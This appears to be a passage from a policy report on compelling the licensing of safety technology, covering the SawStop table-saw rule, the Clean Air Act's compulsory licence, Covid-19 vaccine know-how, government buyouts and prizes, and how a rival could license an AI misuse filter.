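The commission could not solve this problem itself, because it had no power to license patents or control prices. It proposed giving companies three years to comply, partly so they could negotiate licences or develop other systems. Felder, an Austrian company, already sold a saw with an alternative system that detects a hand before it touches the blade, but the saw cost more than $25,000.

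SawStop's owner, the German group TTS, did not say what it would charge for a licence. Feldman (2023), in *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, quotes a 2019 email in which a TTS executive declined to work out licence terms until "it would not be a futile exercise". From TTS's side, there was little point in designing licences that nobody needed yet, but waiting meant that it would negotiate after the rule had strengthened its position. Feldman, one of the commissioners, asked the companies to commit to licensing on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as owners of patents in technical standards often promise to do.

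On February 28, 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to give up patent number 9,724,840 as soon as a rule took effect. It said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle to making safer saws. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* reports that SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, defended the company's right to profit from its innovation at a hearing that day. SawStop had taken the risk of developing the brake and selling it when nobody else would, so it had a good claim to some reward. However, the offer covered only one of its more than 100 patents.

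In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. Feldman and Dziak argued in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) that the lawsuit contradicted Howard's assurance to the commission that "We are not a gatekeeper". A company can enforce its patents and still license them fairly, but SawStop had refused to promise fair licensing. A saw maker that relied on the free patent would still have had to worry about being sued over the others.

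Feldman later became the commission's chairman, and in August 2025 he announced that it would drop several proposals, including the one on saws. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* quotes his objection to rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition". The Federal Trade Commission also called for dropping the saw proposal, arguing that it would force companies to use one firm's patented technology, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The proposed rule would have let companies use any method that passed the test, but the objection had practical merit. The National Consumers League replied that about 4,000 Americans a year lose fingers or other body parts to table saws.

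The CPSC withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, and any future action would have to start with a new one (Federal Register, 2025). A rule would have reduced injuries only gradually, because cheap saws last about ten years and the best ones more than twenty. But withdrawing the proposal left makers free to keep selling saws without the brake. The commission had to choose between a monopoly and preventable amputations because nobody had set licence terms beforehand.

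### The Clean Air Act's compulsory licence

Congress gave environmental regulators the kind of power that the CPSC lacked. Under section 308 of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1970, a court can order a company to license a patent that others need to meet certain pollution limits. These cover new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants and motor vehicles. The text, in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 7608*, sets several conditions:

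- Somebody is using the patent, or intends to use it, for public or commercial purposes, and it is not otherwise reasonably available.
- A company needs it to comply with the limits, and there is no reasonable alternative method.
- Its unavailability may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies to the attorney general, who decides whether the case meets the conditions and may then send it to a federal court. The court can order a licence on reasonable terms after a hearing. This removes most of the extra bargaining power that a mandate creates, because an owner who demands too much may have to accept the court's price.

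The EPA's rules, in force since 1994, add further hurdles. A company may petition the agency for a licence, but each application can cover only one patent, and the company must first have made reasonable efforts to get a licence on similar terms (J. J. Keller, 2022). If the same rules had applied to table saws, a company that needed ten of SawStop's patents would have had to file ten applications. SawStop could also have pointed to Felder's system as a reasonable alternative, even while suing Felder over it.

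No court is known to have ordered a licence under section 308 in more than fifty years. The threat of an order may still have persuaded some owners to negotiate, but it would be more convincing if the procedure were quicker and had ever produced a licence.

The section also covers much less than the Senate first intended. The draft applied to trade secrets and know-how as well as patents, and sent disputes about royalties to arbitration. Senator Howard Baker considered it unworkable to make every industry disclose all its secrets, whether it used them or not (Congressional Record, 1970). The Senate accepted his amendments, which limited the duty to secrets in commercial use and moved disputes to the courts. The final law dropped secrets and know-how.

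That omission may not matter much for a table-saw brake, which is easier to copy than a vaccine. The patents explain the invention, and a competitor can buy a saw and take it apart.

### Vaccine patents and vaccine know-how

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine consists of messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions to human cells, inside tiny droplets of fat. A patent on such a vaccine need not explain how to make a hundred million identical doses. To do that, a manufacturer has to know how fast to mix the ingredients, which suppliers are reliable and why a batch failed. Much of this knowledge is a trade secret, and engineers have never written some of it down.

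| | What the company offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna's pledge, October 2020 | Not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against makers of vaccines during the pandemic | No other company sold a copy during the emergency |
| The South African mRNA hub, from June 2021 | Nothing beyond the pledge | Laboratory batches in February 2022, but no vaccine on the market before the emergency ended in May 2023 |
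| AstraZeneca's partnerships, from 2020 | Licences, materials and technical help | Two billion doses supplied by November 2021, from 25 sites in 15 countries |

In March 2022, Moderna narrowed its pledge not to enforce its COVID-19 patents so that it covered only vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It expected companies elsewhere to respect the patents, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech for infringement.

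The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the hub to teach manufacturers in poorer countries how to make mRNA vaccines. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, chose to copy Moderna's vaccine, partly because of the pledge and partly because much about the vaccine was public. Moderna declined to help. Its chairman, Noubar Afeyan, argued in October 2021 that the company could increase supply more reliably by expanding its own production. This was a serious argument because the engineers who would have taught Afrigen also kept Moderna's factories running.

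Afrigen's scientists worked from published research and made a few laboratory batches in about eight months, which shows that a skilled team can rebuild a good deal without the inventor's help. But they still had to work out large-scale production and prepare for trials in people. Besides the lack of help, timing was a problem, because by the time they had something to develop further, the world had plenty of vaccine and demand was falling.

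AstraZeneca had licensed its vaccine from the University of Oxford and promised to sell it at no profit during the pandemic. In June 2020 it agreed to let the Serum Institute of India make a billion doses, mainly for poorer countries. Even with help, some transfers were slow. The Brazilian institute Fiocruz started by filling vials with an imported ingredient. It signed an agreement in June 2021 to make the ingredient itself, and delivered the first wholly Brazilian doses in February 2022. A plant in Belgium produced much less than expected in early 2021, which led to a bitter dispute with the European Union.

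The comparison exaggerates the value of AstraZeneca's help. The Serum Institute was already the world's largest vaccine maker, while Afrigen was a small company working with a newer technology. A fairer comparison is with Lonza, a Swiss manufacturer that Moderna hired in May 2020. Lonza was making the vaccine's active ingredient in large quantities within a year, with Moderna's instruction. So the know-how could be taught, at least to an experienced manufacturer that Moderna had chosen and was paying.

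### Proposals to compel the sharing of secrets

Levine and Sarnoff (2023) conclude in *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing* that governments should be able to compel the sharing of know-how. They survey the powers that governments already have and suggest that legislators could add more explicit ones. They argue that voluntary licensing failed to meet the needs of the pandemic, and that secrets held back research, testing and regulatory approval as well as production. They think nobody should object to compulsion when it is necessary "to protect lives, health, or the economy".

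Their argument is strongest in an emergency. A court can quickly suspend a patent's effect, but that doesn't help a manufacturer that doesn't know how to make the product. The same limit applied in June 2022, when World Trade Organization members made it easier to override patents on Covid-19 vaccines. India and South Africa had asked for a waiver that also covered undisclosed information, but the final decision left that information out.

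Critics of compelled sharing doubt that a court could enforce it. A judge can order a company to hand over its documents, but cannot easily tell whether they are complete, or make an engineer explain them well. An unwilling company could send thousands of pages and leave out an essential detail. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating the company as compliant only when the recipient can make a working product. The company might then object that it was being blamed for the recipient's incompetence.

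Forcing a company to share a trade secret is harder to undo than forcing it to license a patent. A patent is already public, and a court can end the licence later, but a company that has learned a secret cannot unlearn it. Each new recipient is also another place from which somebody can steal the secret. Confidentiality duties, penalties and limits on the number of recipients help. Even so, a rival's engineers will still remember what they learned when they design their next product.

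The third objection is that companies will invest less in products that a government might make them share. They might also stop writing things down, which would make their own work worse and the law less effective. Supporters can answer that paying the companies would protect investment, and that the public carried much of the risk anyway. For example, the US government gave Moderna almost $1 billion to develop its vaccine and ordered 100 million doses before anyone knew whether it worked. This answer is weaker for a company that developed its product with private money.

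These objections justify limits on compelled sharing but do not rule it out. The trigger that Levine and Sarnoff propose is too broad, because almost any valuable technology protects somebody's health or some part of the economy. The conditions in section 308 would be a better starting point. A government could compel the transfer of a secret only if companies needed it to meet a safety standard, had no reasonable alternative and had tried to buy it on fair terms. The owner should be paid in any case, and the US Constitution might require payment under the takings cases described earlier.

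### Payment without compulsion

A government can also pay the owner enough that it agrees to share. The government can buy the rights to an existing tool or promise a reward for developing a new one.

#### Buyouts

In 1839 the French government bought the daguerreotype, the first practical form of photography, from Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner. It gave both men pensions for life and published the method for anyone to use. The purchase included the secret, so people in other countries were making daguerreotypes within months.

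The price of a buyout must be at least what the owner would lose and at most what the public would gain. In this report's first example of a poison filter, sharing cost the owner $11 million and brought the public $40 million, so any price between the two would leave both better off. But the government, like legislators setting a licence fee, does not know either figure.

In 1998, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way for governments to buy out patents. The government would invite companies to bid for a patent, then offer its owner a price based on the bids, plus a markup because an invention is usually worth more to society than to any one company. If the owner accepted, the government would normally make the invention free for anyone to use. In a few randomly chosen cases, it would instead sell the patent to the highest bidder, so that companies had a reason to bid what they thought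 the patent was worth.

For example, if the bids suggest that a patent is worth $12 million and the markup is 100%, the owner receives $24 million. An auction works less well for secrets, because bidders who have seen a secret may no longer need to buy it. Bidders for a filter could instead test it through an online service and base their bids on its performance, without seeing how it works.

#### Prizes and purchase commitments

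A government that offers a prize sets the amount and the test before anyone has done the work. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that was accurate enough, but the officials in charge did not want a device that only he could make. In 1765 Parliament made half the reward depend on Harrison explaining the watch, and the rest on proof that others could make it too. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, finished a copy in 1769, and James Cook relied on it during his second voyage to the Pacific.

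Harrison thought, with some justification, that Parliament had changed the rules after he had met them. A government that wants the know-how as well as the invention should say so when it announces the prize. It also has to guess how large the prize should be, because nobody will compete for one that is too small and taxpayers will pay more than necessary for one that is too large.

Under an advance purchase commitment, the buyer pays for the use of a product rather than for its invention. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its vaccine, or $19.50 each, if regulators authorised it. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 each for some early doses and in return agreed to supply later ones for no more than $3.50 each.

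Pfizer did not have to teach anyone else to make its vaccine, so this method secures a product without spreading the knowledge behind it. That is a serious drawback if one company cannot make enough. It matters less for software, because a company that has built a filter can supply another million users at little cost.

A government could adapt the idea to the poison filter. It could pay the filter's owner $3 million for each rival's model on which the filter passes an independent test, for up to five models. Four successful installations would bring the owner $12 million, more than the $11 million it loses by sharing. The owner would earn nothing for handing over files that don't work, so it would have a reason to send its engineers to help.

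### What a licence for a misuse filter would need

Suppose instead that the law requires every large AI developer to block requests for help with making poisons, and the only filter good enough belongs to one company. A patent licence would let rivals build a similar filter without being sued, but they would have to find out for themselves how to make it work. A licence that let them run the owner's filter would have to include much more:

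| What the owner delivers | Why the rival needs it | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | To run the filter on its own servers | Install the filter on a clean machine and compare its verdicts with the owner's |
| Thresholds and instructions for setting them | Its users and model differ from the owner's | Measure missed and wrongly blocked requests at each setting |
| Test data and records of past failures | To find out whether the filter still works after a change | Compare them with the owner's internal records |
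| Training data, or retraining by the owner | To adapt the filter to new products and languages | Retrain a copy and test it again |
| Updates | Attackers find new ways to word requests | Compare the rival's version with the owner's every few months |
| Engineers' help | To solve problems that nobody wrote down | Log the questions and how long the answers took |

The rival would also have to protect the weights and data from theft, use them only for the filter, and report any new way around it to the owner. The training data might contain recipes for poisons, so a rival with poor security should not receive the data. The owner could instead retrain the filter for that rival.

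Neither company could be trusted to judge whether the delivery was complete. The owner would gain by saying it had done enough, and the rival might complain in order to pay less. A government institute that tests AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could decide instead, or the two companies could agree on a private evaluator.

The evaluator could ask a team that had not built the filter to make it work from what the owner had delivered, as Parliament did with Harrison's watch. It would then run the same 2,000 hidden test requests through the owner's system, the evaluator's copy and the rival's copy. If the owner's system missed 40 requests, or 2%, a difference of up to about one percentage point could be due to chance. If the evaluator's copy also missed about 2% but the rival's missed 9%, the files were probably complete. The rival would need more help or better engineers,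 and the log of questions and answers would help show which. If both copies missed 9%, the owner had probably left something out.

The court or regulator could hold back part of the fee until the filter passed, and release the rest in instalments as each update passed. This would be slow and expensive for a tool that might be obsolete in a year. For many filters it would be simpler to require the owner to screen rivals' requests at a capped price and to guarantee continued supply. The weights would stay in one place, and the owner would have to maintain only one version. If rivals did not want to send their users' requests to a competitor, a neutral company could run the filter for all of them, and only that company would need the know-how.
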